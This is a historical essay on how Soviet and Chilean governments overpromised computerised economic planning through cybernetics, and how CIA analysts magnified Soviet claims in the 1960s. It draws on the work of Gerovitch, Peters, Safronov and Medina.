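# How governments overpromised computerised decision-making: Soviet and Chilean cybernetics and today's national AI strategies

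## Cybernetics, planned economies and the two countries in outline

In the 1960s and early 1970s the governments of the Soviet Union and Chile set out to manage their national industries with computers. Soviet scientists and officials tried repeatedly between 1959 and 1989 to build a nationwide computer network, but none of the attempts described in Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* succeeded. Chile's Project Cybersyn began in 1971 and ended with the military coup of September 1973. Its builders never completely put it into operation, according to Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). Both projects borrowed their vocabulary from cybernetics, then a new science of control. Governments today publish national AI strategies, which set goals, spending and targets for artificial intelligence, and some contain similar commitments.

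### Cybernetics and feedback

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in 1948 and described it as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine". Two years later he extended it to society, and others soon applied it to all kinds of organisations. The word comes from the Greek for steering, and *Computer sciences and synthesis* (2022) traces it to the French physicist Ampère, who used it in 1834 for the science of civil government.

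The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, which means using information about the results of an action to correct the next one. A household thermostat does this. If it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, it turns on the heating, keeps measuring the temperature, and turns the heating off when the room reaches 20. It needs no theory of the weather and works the same way whether the cold comes from an open window or from winter, which helps to explain why feedback appealed to people with something complicated to control.

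It also depends on a few other things. The reading has to be prompt. If the room warms by 3 degrees an hour and the thermometer runs an hour late, the heating stays on an hour too long and the room reaches 23 degrees. The reading also has to be accurate, and a tenant who likes the heat but does not pay for it can drape a wet cloth over the thermometer to make it read low. The heating has to be strong enough to make a difference. Finally, somebody has to choose the target of 20 degrees, and people who share a house do not always agree on the temperature.

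Cybernetic ideas soon spread from thermostats to whole economies, as Slava Gerovitch, a historian of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes in his Baltic Worlds essay *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009). Wiener and his colleagues saw machines, organisms and societies as systems that pursue goals by sending out signals and receiving information about the results. Soviet economists who took up the idea regarded economic planning as one giant feedback system. In thermostat terms, the output target is the temperature setting, a factory's production report is the thermometer reading, and the planners' next decision about steel or wages is the switch. In Britain, the consultant Stafford Beer took a similar approach to the firm. He modelled its management on the human nervous system and looked for ways to keep the whole stable while keeping its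 parts independent.

Gerovitch objects that the shared vocabulary masked differences in the nature and scale of what it described. Regulating an economy involves many thousands of products instead of a single room temperature, and the people who report on those products have a stake in the answer. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) lists the problems that remain even where the arithmetic is feasible: people can distort data, goals can conflict, inventions change what is possible, and no calculation determines who controls the system. The paper still treats Cybersyn as a serious example of planning by feedback, because the Chilean system collected data in many places, passed only some problems upwards and left the decisions to people.

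### How a Soviet plan came together

The Soviet state owned the factories and told them what to produce. Gosplan, the state planning committee, had drawn up the national plan since the 1920s, while a separate body, the Central Statistical Administration, collected figures on what the economy had done. This division became important once both agencies wanted the computers.

One of the more useful accounts of the yearly routine comes from an insider. F. I. Kushnirsky worked for almost 14 years at the Ukrainian branch of a Gosplan research institute before he emigrated, and Kushnirsky (1982), in *Soviet Planning*, describes three stages:

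1. In the first quarter of the year Gosplan worked out "control figures" for the following year: rough output targets, with ceilings on employment, wages and other resources. It did so while still closing the accounts for the previous year. The apparatus of the Communist Party's Central Committee took the final decisions. Gosplan then passed the figures to the ministries, each of which ran a branch of industry such as coal or chemicals, and the ministries divided them among their enterprises.
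2. In the second and third quarters information travelled upwards. Each enterprise turned its totals into a detailed draft plan. If it wanted to depart from the control figures it had to persuade its ministry, which then had to persuade Gosplan.
3. Once the political leadership had approved the whole, binding targets went back down to the ministries and enterprises.

Kushnirsky counted this as one and a half iterations, because planners sent figures down, enterprises sent drafts up, and planners sent final targets down with no further reply. Since the planners made major changes after the drafts had left the factories, an enterprise could receive final targets quite unlike its own projections. Gosplan also calculated output in broad product groups, and its direct calculations covered about 40 per cent of all products. Somebody then had to split each total into actual sizes and models, and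 there is no unique mathematical way to do that.

The larger problem was that enterprises had reasons to skew their reports. They wanted low output targets and generous supplies because they expected their superiors to cut whatever they requested, knew from experience that materials arrived late or not at all, and earned bigger bonuses under an easy plan. Gosplan's staff knew this and distrusted the figures. As the draft plan neared completion, ministers and the heads of the republics' planning committees came to Gosplan day after day with diagrams and tables to press for more resources. Even population forecasts were open to bargaining. For the 1976–80 plan, Ukrainian planners forecast a larger population for Ukraine than Gosplan did, because a larger population meant a larger allocation for consumption. Gosplan's figure more or less prevailed.

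Until 1965, Soviet enterprises earned large bonuses for exceeding the plan, so they sought low targets. Reformers then began paying more for planned output than for output above the plan, expecting managers to volunteer for higher targets. Managers asked for even lower ones. A high target was risky because missing it brought penalties, and a manager could make up for the smaller bonus rate on output above the plan by exceeding an easier plan by a wider margin.

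The economic historian Mark Harrison argues in *Gosplan* (2004) that Gosplan's plans were too general to have much influence on particular factories, and that the ministries kept surprising autonomy. Gosplan often planned "from the achieved level", adding an increment to last year's result. Enterprises learned to exploit that too by hiding capacity, since a factory that revealed its full capacity this year could expect a higher target the next.

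In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev's government replaced most of the ministries with regional economic councils, and Gosplan had to combine plans drawn up in the regions. In *Academy of Sciences and New Approaches to Economic Planning in the USSR* (2024), the economic historian Alexey Safronov cites a complaint of May 1958 from the head of the Russian republic's planning committee that 10 of its 67 regional councils had still not sent in their construction plans for that year, so the planners did not fully know what the republic was building. Officials were receptive to scientists who offered to restore order by calculation without abolishing the councils. Khrushchev's successors brought the ministries back in 1965.

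### Chile's sudden public sector

Salvador Allende, Chile's first democratically elected Socialist president, took office in November 1970 and intended to make the country socialist by constitutional means. In *Project Cybersyn*, Medina lists three ways Allende's government gained control of companies: nationalisation, expropriation and "intervention", in which the state installed its own manager. By the end of 1971 the government had moved all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries out of private hands.

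CORFO, the state development corporation, was responsible for leading this process and now had to manage what it acquired. Factory workers' real wages had risen by an average of 30 per cent by November 1971, and consumption grew by 11.6 per cent in Allende's first year. Prices would rise if production failed to keep up, and the government spoke of a "battle of production". Meanwhile, foreign reserves were dwindling, and the United States cut off credit and worked to sabotage the economy. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held the third-highest post at CORFO, wrote to Beer for advice.

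Gosplan had half a century of routine behind it but could not trust all the reports it received. CORFO had taken on its new factories over about a year, and its reports came monthly or yearly, too late to act on. So the two governments wanted rather different things from a computer, though both described the need in terms of control.

The two cases barely overlap in time. The Soviet government ordered the design of a State Network of Computer Centres eight years before Beer reached Santiago. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov hoped to use that network to run OGAS, a nationwide automated system for accounting, planning and management.

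| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Soviet Union | Regional economic councils replace most industrial ministries |
| 1959 | Soviet Union | Attempts to build a nationwide computer network begin |
| October 1961 | Soviet Union | The Party's new Programme gives cybernetics a role in building communism |
| 1963 | Soviet Union | The government founds the Central Economic Mathematical Institute and orders the design of the State Network of Computer Centres |
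| 1965 | Soviet Union | The ministries return, along with an economic reform |
| 1966 | Soviet Union | The Central Statistical Administration takes charge of the network |
| 1967 | Soviet Union | The Central Economic Mathematical Institute receives its first computer |
| November 1970 | Chile | Allende takes office |
| November 1971 | Chile | Beer arrives and proposes a computer system for industry |
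| March 1972 | Chile | Preliminary forecasting software produces its first results |
| October 1972 | Chile | Truck owners strike; the government uses the project's telex network to direct supplies |
| 11 September 1973 | Chile | A military coup overthrows Allende and ends the project |
| 1989 | Soviet Union | The last attempts at a nationwide network come to an end |

### Visions, plans and results

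An overpromise is a public commitment about what a system will decide, when it will do so or how much it will save, made before the parts needed to deliver it exist. A scientist's private hope does not count. A failed project was not necessarily overpromised, because a government with working parts may have made a reasonable promise before a coup stopped the work.

Official statements about computers can be visions, plans or reports of results, and it is easy to slip from one to another. A vision describes what machines could do some day, but sets no date by which people could judge it wrong. A plan sets a date and a budget, so people can check it when the date arrives. A report of results describes what exists now, so an inspector can check it today.

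Aksel Berg, an admiral and engineer who chaired the Soviet Academy of Sciences' cybernetics council, wrote in 1962 that computers "will solve the problem of continuous optimal planning and control". Although he gave no date, the claim fits the definition of an overpromise, because the country was badly short of computers when he told the public what they would decide. Five years later, the Central Economic Mathematical Institute got its first computer, which was slow and unreliable, and had to install it in a local high school.

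Beer's proposal of November 1971 was closer to a plan, in which the system would begin to help the Chilean government with actual decisions by March 1972, four months later. He made this commitment to a client, so whether it became an overpromise depends on what the government then told the public.

A declassified CIA assessment of Soviet computing found that after two decades fewer than 10 per cent of enterprises had a computerised management system, and that these systems mostly handled accounting. The second finding matters as much as the first, because a system used for bookkeeping counts as installed but does no planning.

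### What the historians worked from

Most of what follows about the two countries comes from four historians. Gerovitch used Soviet publications, memoirs, CIA reports and papers from the John F. Kennedy Library. Benjamin Peters says in an excerpt from his book, posted in 2016, that he worked in Moscow archives and conducted dozens of interviews after Gerovitch put him in touch with people in Kiev. Peters's book was based on a draft article by Gerovitch, so their accounts are not independent. Safronov read the records of Gosplan's governing board in the Russian State Archive of the Economy. For *The Gosplan Automated Planning System as a Necessary Step* (2019), he also interviewed three former heads of Gosplan's computing centre. Medina used archives and interviews for her history of the Chilean project.

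Files of this kind document negotiation very well, because they preserve successive drafts and objections and show which agency wanted what and when. Before they opened, outsiders had to rely largely on published Soviet sources and on émigrés such as Kushnirsky. The files are much less informative about anything people preferred not to write down. Peters told Hutchings, in *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, that Soviet management ran on informal relations as much as on formal hierarchy, and informal deals leave few written records. Kushnirsky adds that researchers risked their jobs if Gosplan rejected their results, which must have reduced written dissent. A ministry's file can also record a factory's reported output without showing whether the figure was true.

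Historians' conclusions also depend on which archives they use. Gerovitch, who follows the cyberneticians and their proposals, finds that the bureaucracy felt threatened and stalled the reform through endless reviews. Safronov, working from the planners' side in *Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations of Computerization of Planning in the USSR* (2022), concludes that officials did not oppose computerisation as such. He blames weak hardware and software, the difficulty of turning planning into algorithms, and every agency's wish to lead the project on its own terms. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an agency can want computers and still block a rival's. But the sources on both sides may be biased, because scientists who lost an argument tend to remember obstruction and former heads of a computing centre have reasons to remember technical difficulty.

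## How Soviet scientists turned cybernetics into a Party commitment

In May 1950 Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, mocked the Harvard professor Howard Aiken for hoping that a computer could forecast booms and slumps in the American economy from figures on output, payrolls and loans. Agapov compared this to a story in which a ruined lord buys a newspaper dated the day after tomorrow, reads the racing results and wins back his fortune. Eleven years later the Soviet Communist Party promised in its Programme to use computers widely in planning.

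*Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov* (Shilov and Kitov, 2021), a commemorative volume on an army engineer who did a good deal to bring about the change, reprints Agapov's article. Agapov was less hostile to computers than to the people who owned them. He liked the idea that machines might spare scientists sorting, counting and long calculations, but ridiculed the idea that machines could think or rescue capitalism from its slumps. A later writer could therefore defend socialist-owned computers without contradicting much of what he wrote.

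### The campaign of 1950–55

Gerovitch concludes in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015) that Agapov had not read Norbert Wiener and knew of him only from an issue of *Time*. Soviet libraries then withdrew Wiener's *Cybernetics*, and later critics did not read it either. From 1952 philosophers and journalists attacked cybernetics as a pseudo-science. They accused capitalists of wanting robots to replace workers who might strike and soldiers who might refuse to fight. Some called cybernetics both worthless and a dangerous weapon. The *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* made the official view clear in 1954 when it defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience".

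Historians disagree about who was behind the press attacks on cybernetics. Valery Shilov, co-editor of the Kitov volume, counts about ten articles and believes somebody in authority commissioned them. Three came out close together in the summer of 1952, two of them in magazines with long production schedules, so the authors were probably writing at the same time. None of the authors was an engineer or natural scientist, and some had close ties to the security services. Shilov cites no order from above, so his case rests on these dates and biographies. Gerovitch thinks writers took the early attacks as a signal and joined in.

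Shilov also points out that the campaign against cybernetics was preventive. Stalin's ideologists had wrecked the careers of working geneticists, but they had no careers to wreck in cybernetics because nobody in the Soviet Union yet called himself a cyberneticist. That also made the verdict fairly easy to reverse.

The armed forces, meanwhile, needed computers. In January 1950 the government had two secret teams compete to build a large one. Seven copies of the winning machine, the Strela, went into military service. People who worked on such machines chose their words carefully, saying "storage" instead of "memory" and "the statistical theory of electrical signal transmission with noise" instead of "information theory".

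### How three mathematicians reversed the verdict

Anatoly Kitov came across Wiener's book in 1951 or 1952 in the secret library of a computer design bureau, where he represented the Ministry of Defence. He needed a marshal of artillery to support his request to read it. He decided that cybernetics was a serious science and drafted an article saying so. His former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, agreed to sign it as co-author and suggested a third name, Sergei Sobolev. Sobolev was deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy and had worked on the atomic and hydrogen bombs, which made it awkward for philosophers to accuse him of being duped by the Americans.

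*Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) describes how the article came to be published. The editors of *Questions of Philosophy*, which kept printing attacks on cybernetics, agreed to publish it if the Party gave permission. Officials at Party headquarters told the authors that attitudes had to change but could not change at once, and that they should first give public lectures. Kitov and Lyapunov lectured through 1953 and 1954, after Stalin's death had made the subject safer. The article appeared in August 1955.

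The authors spent little effort reconciling cybernetics with official philosophy and argued mainly that it worked. They also summarised Wiener's criticisms of capitalism with approval. They turned the charge of serving the enemy against their opponents by suggesting that foreigners might have organised the attacks to hold back Soviet research, though Peters doubts that they believed this.

The same issue carried a second defence, by Ernest Kolman, a Party philosopher with a long record of denouncing mathematicians on ideological grounds. In a 1954 lecture, Kolman had argued that the capitalists would hardly pay for institutes, congresses and magazines on a subject with nothing in it. The argument was weak, since governments and foundations do pay for things that fail, but it was hard for a Soviet critic to answer. American officials soon reasoned about Soviet spending in much the same way.

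Kitov and Lyapunov stood to gain the right to publish and teach in a field on which they had staked their careers. Kitov had run the Ministry of Defence's new Computing Centre No. 1 since 1954 and had obtained one of the seven Strela computers for it. Kolman's motives are less clear, and his recollections are unreliable. In 1978 he wrote that a letter to a Central Committee secretary had got him permission to read Wiener in the closed collection. In his 1982 memoirs he claimed that the same letter had made the works of Wiener, Einstein and Bohr available to everybody. Shilov finds no grounds for the later claim.

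### Cyberspeak

Once cybernetics was respectable, it spread quickly, in large part because of its vocabulary, which Gerovitch calls "cyberspeak". In his Baltic Worlds essay he traces it to ten meetings that the Macy Foundation sponsored in the United States between 1946 and 1953, where mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and social scientists borrowed one another's terms. They took "homeostasis" from physiology, "feedback" from control engineering and "entropy" from thermodynamics, and applied them all to organisms, machines and societies.

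Wiener himself started with the servomechanism, which uses feedback to drive a motor to a set position, for example to turn a heavy gun to a chosen angle. An engineer can write equations for the motor, measure the delay and see within seconds whether the gun settles on the angle or swings past it.

In their 1955 article, Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov replaced the servomechanism with the digital computer, which they treated as a general regulating machine for any control system. They also changed Wiener's "feedback mechanism" to "the theory of feedback". This mattered because anyone can check whether a mechanism works, while a theory of feedback could cover things for which nobody had yet built a mechanism.

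Three years later the same authors published several more definitions of cybernetics, one of which covered control in machines, living organisms and human society. By 1961 Soviet cyberneticists were describing the whole national economy as "a complex cybernetic system" with an enormous number of interconnected control loops. The Russian language made this extension from machines to society easier, because *upravlenie* means both controlling a machine and running a ministry or an economy. Translators used the word in the subtitle of Wiener's book, and officials used it every day for the management of industry.

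The description is partly right, since a factory does receive orders, act on them and report back. The successes behind the computer's reputation, however, were of a different kind. Kitov's centre did the ballistic calculations for the first Soviet satellites, which follow known laws, and anybody tracking a satellite could compare its path with the prediction. But factory directors hid spare capacity from the planners, for the reasons that Kushnirsky and Harrison give. The cyberneticists went from guns and satellites to the whole country without a comparable test, such as planning one region's industry by computer for a year and setting the results beside those of a region planned by hand.

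### Kitov's two letters

On 7 January 1959, three weeks before the Party's Twenty-First Congress, Kitov wrote to Nikita Khrushchev. Khrushchev had been trying to cut administrative staff, and Kitov told him bluntly that the cuts were largely fictitious, because agencies abolished vacant posts or the people they dismissed found similar work elsewhere. The savings were also tiny compared with what the country lost each year through bad management. Kitov proposed replacing "manual and personal forms of management" with automated systems, and asked Khrushchev to make this one of the main tasks of the new seven-year plan.

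He proposed that the government first install computers in the largest enterprises, ministries and regional economic councils, then link them into groups, and only later join the groups into one national system. He warned against abolishing any office until its electronic replacement was working reliably. He also expected resistance, and asked for a special state body with power to inspect agencies, redesign their work and compel them to automate. He wrote that the effort was bound to fail if the agencies could decide for themselves. He recommended a senior Gosplan official and the admiral Aksel Berg to set up the new body.

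Kitov also promised, in the style of the time, that the system would ensure the complete victory of socialism over capitalism. Still, his private letter set out stages and named the likely obstacle, which made it very different from the public claims that followed.

Leonid Brezhnev, then a Central Committee secretary, called Kitov in. By Kitov's account, Brezhnev explained that when problems arose the leadership preferred to consult leading workers and collective farmers, and Kitov asked whether Brezhnev would also consult them if he fell ill. A former colleague recalled that a commission under Berg then approved the proposal, but no historian had studied the commission's papers when Kuteinikov and Shilov published Kitov's letter. Kuteinikov and Shilov suspect that the letter also prompted a June 1959 decision in which the Central Committee told Gosplan and other agencies to plan the introduction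 of electronics throughout the economy. That decision concerned the automation of production, and the leadership did not take up the nationwide management system.

In the autumn Kitov tried again, with a project his colleagues called the "Red Book". He proposed joining all the country's computers in a single network of centres, which would do both economic and defence work in peacetime and switch entirely to defence in an emergency. Peters notes that recent scholarship treats this as the first proposal anywhere for a nationwide computer network for civilian use. Starting with the armed forces made some sense, since they had the machines. But economic planners would have lost the network in wartime, just when supplies were hardest to organise. Kitov opened the letter by sharply criticising the leaders of the Ministry of Defence, where he worked, for being slow to adopt computers.

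A commission under Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky rejected Kitov's project, arguing that military and civilian tasks must not mix. Kitov recalled in a 1996 interview that his listeners, mostly officers, told him in protest that the army would do no economic work at all. The Party expelled him, the ministry removed him as the centre's deputy head, and the army later discharged him.

Kitov believed that powerful people feared for their jobs. Virtual Computer Museum's *The Unified State Network of Computing Centers*, an admiring account of his career, repeats this explanation. He may have been right, but the evidence is his own recollection. He was an officer, and the army may simply have punished him for complaining about his superiors to the head of the government, whatever its leaders thought of computers. The punishment did not end his career, and he later designed a management system for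 the Ministry of the Radio Industry.

In November 1959 Kitov presented a civilian version of the idea to a national conference on computing, with Berg and Lyapunov as co-authors. Under this plan, state computing centres would first do calculations for enterprises that had no computer, and would later form one network for accounting, planning, supply, banking and transport. Gerovitch, in a chapter of the Shilov and Kitov volume, thinks Berg and Lyapunov lent their names to give the proposal weight.

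### Berg's council and the sciences it sheltered

In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a Council on Cybernetics with Berg as chairman. It began with eight sections, among them economics, biology, linguistics and a "special" one for military work. By 1967 it had added sections on chemistry, psychology, transport and justice.

Scientists had good reasons to join. Under Stalin, as Gerovitch tells it, ideologists could overrule a researcher by quoting philosophy. Computers seemed objective, and their results did not depend on who was in favour. Many scientists and engineers hoped that exact language would drive dogma out of their subjects and perhaps out of government. Peters suggests that officials after Stalin liked the prospect of thorough control without the violence.

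The council also protected researchers whose subjects Stalin's ideologists had suppressed, allowing them to return to those subjects under new names. Geneticists had suffered under the followers of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected Mendel's laws of heredity with Stalin's support, and they could now work on "biological cybernetics". Structural linguists became cybernetic linguists. Economists who used mathematics, which had been politically risky, called their subject "economic cybernetics".

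The recovery of genetics is the best argument against treating the whole episode as a story of empty promises. Geneticists who got their laboratories back benefited even if computers could not plan steel production and nobody ever built the network. Peters cautions, drawing on the historian Loren Graham, that the health of Soviet science depended more on money than on freedom, and that physics had done very well under Stalin. This is a fair warning against crediting cybernetics with everything good that happened in Soviet science after 1955, but it has little bearing on genetics, where the obstacle had been the ban itself.

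Every discipline the council sheltered benefited from a wide definition of cybernetics and from the Party's high hopes for it, so none had much reason to ask the economists for proof of their promises. The mathematicians could not agree on what the subject was. Andrei Kolmogorov based it on information, Andrei Markov on causal networks and Lyapunov on set theory. Another scientist, Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, used the word to mean a mess, telling Lyapunov that he had made "a complete cybernetics" by putting a letter in the wrong envelope. In 1964 Igor Poletaev, who had written an early Soviet book on cybernetics, complained that colleagues were turning it into an "all-encompassing science of sciences".

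### The Programme and the 1963 resolution

In October 1961 the council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, just in time for the Party's Twenty-Second Congress. Its contributors included mathematicians, computer specialists, economists and linguists, according to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. Those who wrote on the economy proposed many regional computer centres to collect and process economic data. The centres would be linked and would eventually form a single automated system for managing the whole economy.

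The congress adopted a new Party Programme that included cybernetics among the sciences that would build communism. The congress of early 1959 had approved seven-year targets that mentioned computers only as a means of running production processes. The new Programme added planning, accounting, statistics and management, the fields that Kitov and Berg had been pressing for. Khrushchev told the delegates that it was "imperative" to organise the wider use of computers.

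The Programme gave the scientists a text they could quote to any official who obstructed them, and it gave Khrushchev and his colleagues a modern remedy for an administrative reform that was going badly. By 1963 the bureaucracy that ran industry, which Khrushchev had meant to shrink, had almost tripled. The remedy committed them to very little, because the Programme's sentence on computers was a vision in the sense used earlier, with no date, no number of machines and no mention of a network.

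Berg went further in 1962 with his claim about "continuous optimal planning and control". "Continuous" meant that planners would revise the plan as reports came in, instead of going through the yearly round of control figures, drafts and bargaining. "Optimal" meant that they would find the best plan, which presupposes that somebody has decided what counts as best. Berg aimed the passage at "some conservatives" who refused to understand elementary truths, so he was evidently arguing with unconvinced people at home. He also had a practical interest in persuading them, since the promise that computers would solve planning was a strong reason to build more computers. The government authorised new computer factories in these years, although Gerovitch finds that officials remained sceptical about any radical reform of economic management. CIA analysts, however, read the same texts as settled policy.

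In 1963 the Party and the government passed a resolution that opened the computerisation programme. It called for the design of the State Network of Computer Centres, with Glushkov in the leading role. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, founded the same year, was to work out how a computerised system for managing the whole economy would operate. The institute's staff started in a few crowded rooms and did not get their own building until the mid-1970s.

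The leadership had accepted something close to the network Kitov had campaigned for, but it never created the powerful body he thought the network needed. Kuteinikov and Shilov argue that it could not have done so, because an agency with the right to inspect and reorganise every ministry would have pushed the Party's own organs aside. Without that body, the ministries and enterprises continued to decide whether and how to automate, an arrangement Kitov had told Khrushchev would fail.

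## How American intelligence magnified the Soviet claims

Soviet ministries still decided for themselves whether to use computers when senior officials in Washington began to fear that the Soviet Union would soon run its whole economy with them. The fear came largely from Soviet publications, in which scientists described future computer networks to win support at home. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) took these writings as a guide to government policy, and an adviser to President Kennedy based a forecast for 1970 on the analysts' warnings. Gerovitch traces this sequence in his Baltic Worlds essay.

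### From Soviet publicity to the White House

In August 1961, two months before the Party adopted its new Programme, senior CIA researchers reported that the Soviet leaders were ready to apply cybernetic control to the economy and to "the shaping of society as a whole". The agency set up a special branch to study the subject, and the analyst John J. Ford led its task force. The task force reported that Soviet policy makers had taken up cybernetics on an unprecedented scale, and warned that the resulting gains in productivity might let them disrupt world markets.

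On 15 October 1962 Ford gave an informal talk at the home of Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense. His audience included the Attorney General, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother. The talk broke off when news arrived that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. Officials asked Ford for more, and two days later he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a special assistant to the president. Ford argued that the Communist countries had a joint programme to win the Cold War through cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for it. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position.

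On 20 October, at the height of the missile crisis, Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviets a tremendous advantage. He warned that by 1970 they might have whole enterprises or groups of industries under "closed-loop, feedback control employing self-teaching computers". He wrote that "we are finished" if Americans kept neglecting cybernetics.

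Under closed-loop control, a computer acts on its own readings without human intervention, as a thermostat does. In a more modest arrangement, the computer displays the readings and a person decides what to do. In 1962 very few people had closed-loop control of even one steel mill, let alone a group of industries. Schlesinger did write "may", so he was describing a danger rather than making a firm prediction. But he gave a date for the computerised economy, which the Party Programme had not done.

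### What the experts concluded

The White House soon had a calmer opinion. On 1 November the economist Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel prize, wrote to Walter Heller, Kennedy's chief economic adviser. Arrow thought that Soviet work on mathematical planning was no more than the operations research that American corporations already did, using mathematics for practical decisions such as how much stock to hold. He wrote that the Soviets were collecting a great deal of economic data, but nobody had worked out how to make good use of "this enormous pile of material". He also argued that computers would not bring the American economy perfect stability. The government could make its policy much more efficient simply by improving its intelligence, and a computer might serve only as "a mystical symbol of accuracy".

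Gerovitch presents these remarks as part of an expert panel's work, but the letter he cites is older than the panel. On 28 November, almost four weeks after Arrow wrote, Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up the panel. Arrow was a leading economist, but his sceptical letter had evidently not settled the matter.

Wiesner had no grudge against cybernetics. He had run the electrical engineering department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and regarded Norbert Wiener as his mentor. The biophysicist Walter Rosenblith chaired his panel, which included Arrow, the mathematician John Tukey, the psychologist George Miller and the computer scientist Willis Ware. Ware worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military, and had seen some Soviet computing for himself in 1959, when he visited the Soviet Union with a delegation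 of eight computer specialists. RAND's report series *Soviet Cybernetics Technology* dates back to that visit.

The panel met several times in 1963, until Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation ended its work. Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence who also took part, recalled in his 1991 memoirs that the CIA had sent the president a thick report on a Soviet plot to conquer the world with cybernetics. The panel reported that the document was "a fairy story". "Alas, our panel was too honest," Simon wrote. By his account, if the panel had found the danger genuine, artificial intelligence research would have had as much money as it could spend for a long time.

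Simon was writing almost thirty years later, when the Soviet project's outcome was known, and the anecdote flatters him. Arrow's letter is better evidence because he reached much the same judgement in 1962, without hindsight. Still, Simon pointed out that in such inquiries the people best able to judge the threat were among those who stood to gain from confirming it. CIA analysts assigned to Soviet cybernetics also stood to gain if it seemed important.

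Wiesner thought the idea of a "cybernetics gap" was "ridiculous in the extreme". Yet when the Hungarian émigré George Paloczi-Horvath sent him a manuscript warning that Americans would soon worry about a "computer-gap" and a "programmer-gap", Wiesner sponsored his further research and the publication of the revised book. In 1964, after leaving office, Wiesner went to the Soviet Union to see the results of what he called the "cybernetics binge". The only modern automated production plant he could find was one that bottled champagne. He could not have seen everything, but his hosts probably showed him the best they had.

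### The network on paper and the machines that existed

The reports continued despite the panel's scepticism. In February 1964 the CIA sent a secret study to about a hundred people in the Defense Department, the State Department, NASA and other agencies. The study listed a Soviet plan for a "Unified Information Net" among the strategic threats. This was apparently the agency's name for the network of computer centres that the Soviet government had ordered scientists to design in 1963. Two more reports followed, the second of which was the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966).

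| Date | American claim | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | By 1970, self-teaching computers might manage whole groups of industries | In 1965 American visitors found that most computer control was still at the planning stage or only assisted human operators |
| February 1964 | Architects were drawing up plans for a Moscow centre for economic information, on a chosen site | The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which was to design the system, had a few crowded rooms and no computer. It got its own building in the mid-1970s |
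| January 1965 | "Satellite" computer centres would be connected region by region by 1967 | Most centres had one machine and no link to any other. In 1967 the institute received its first computer and put it in a school |
| October 1966 | 350 computer centres might become nodes of the network | In 1968 the whole of Lithuania had nine computers |

The institute eventually built a "network" of two computers. Its own Ural-14B was so weak that the staff connected it to a more powerful machine at their Leningrad branch to run a few experimental simulations.

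Some of the CIA's individual statements may well have been accurate. Architects could have been drawing plans in 1964 for a building that the institute occupied ten years later. The problem was how the analysts put such facts together. Near the beginning of their 1966 report, they called the Unified Information Network a "planned application" and judged that the Soviets were "still at an early stage" of research and development. Some twenty pages later, they described the same network as "under construction" and "destined to become the 'nervous system' of the Soviet Government".

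The figure of 350 has a similar weakness. The number of centres that might become nodes rose from 240 to 350 during 1965, but according to a footnote the extra 110 were "built or identified" that year, so some of them may have already existed. No source in the report shows that any of the 350 was connected to another.

The analysts also reported that the number of cybernetics institutes had roughly doubled in 1965, with new ones in six cities. By their own account, the institutes in Yerevan and Baku were reorganised computer centres. The one in Yerevan was to apply cybernetics to economics, machine translation, sociology and archaeology. Soviet scholars in many fields had been adopting the cybernetic label for protection or prestige, so the number of institutes partly reflected how useful the label was.

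The same report contains evidence for a more sober conclusion. In September 1965 Soviet engineers held a conference on automatic control in Odessa and on a steamship in the Black Sea. Americans who attended got the impression that Soviet computers mostly processed and displayed data for human operators, and had not reached the closed-loop control that Schlesinger had feared for 1970. The CIA analysts also recognised that Soviet industry could not yet make enough good computers, and they expected it to be some years before the country's best new design, the BESM-6, was widely available. Their overall finding was still a "marked acceleration" in the programme.

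The alarm also spread beyond secret reports. In a public paper at Georgetown University in November 1964, Ford suggested that new information techniques in government might become an area of international competition over the next 15 years. In 1967 Colonel Raymond Sleeper of the US Air Force warned that a "cybernated" command centre in Moscow could impose the system on Americans unless they understood these trends.

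### Reading advocates as if they were the government

CIA analysts made their mistake mainly by inferring a programme from the publications of people who wanted one. The Party had allowed scientists to argue for a network without giving anybody the power to build it, but because officials controlled the Soviet press, it was easy to assume that whatever scientists published was government policy. Berg's complaint about "conservatives" was a clue to this, and an analyst could have asked who they were and whether any of them ran a ministry.

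A July 1964 study of Soviet artificial intelligence, CIA (1964), is a clear example of this reasoning. The CIA drew chiefly on open Soviet literature and rated Soviet research about level with American work. It noted that Soviet scientists were unusually free to debate whether machines could think, and took this freedom as proof that the regime considered the field important. In June 1962, about 1,000 specialists had attended a conference in Moscow where mathematicians, physiologists and philosophers argued over that question. But such a debate does not show that a country has thinking machines, and officials may tolerate it because it does them little harm.

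The compilers also expected that Soviet engineers would "probably" be able to produce the equipment once scientists had turned their theories into designs. Two years later, their colleagues identified production as the weak point.

Publications are fairly good evidence of what their authors want and which ideas officials will permit, but poor evidence of how many machines have arrived, whether the machines are connected, who is paying, and whether any agency can make a factory hand over its data. The CIA's *Weekly Surveyor* included an item on Glushkov's cybernetics institute in Kiev taken from *Neues Deutschland*, the newspaper of East Germany's ruling party. The item's figure of 2,600 employees may have been right, but a large institute does not amount to a national network.

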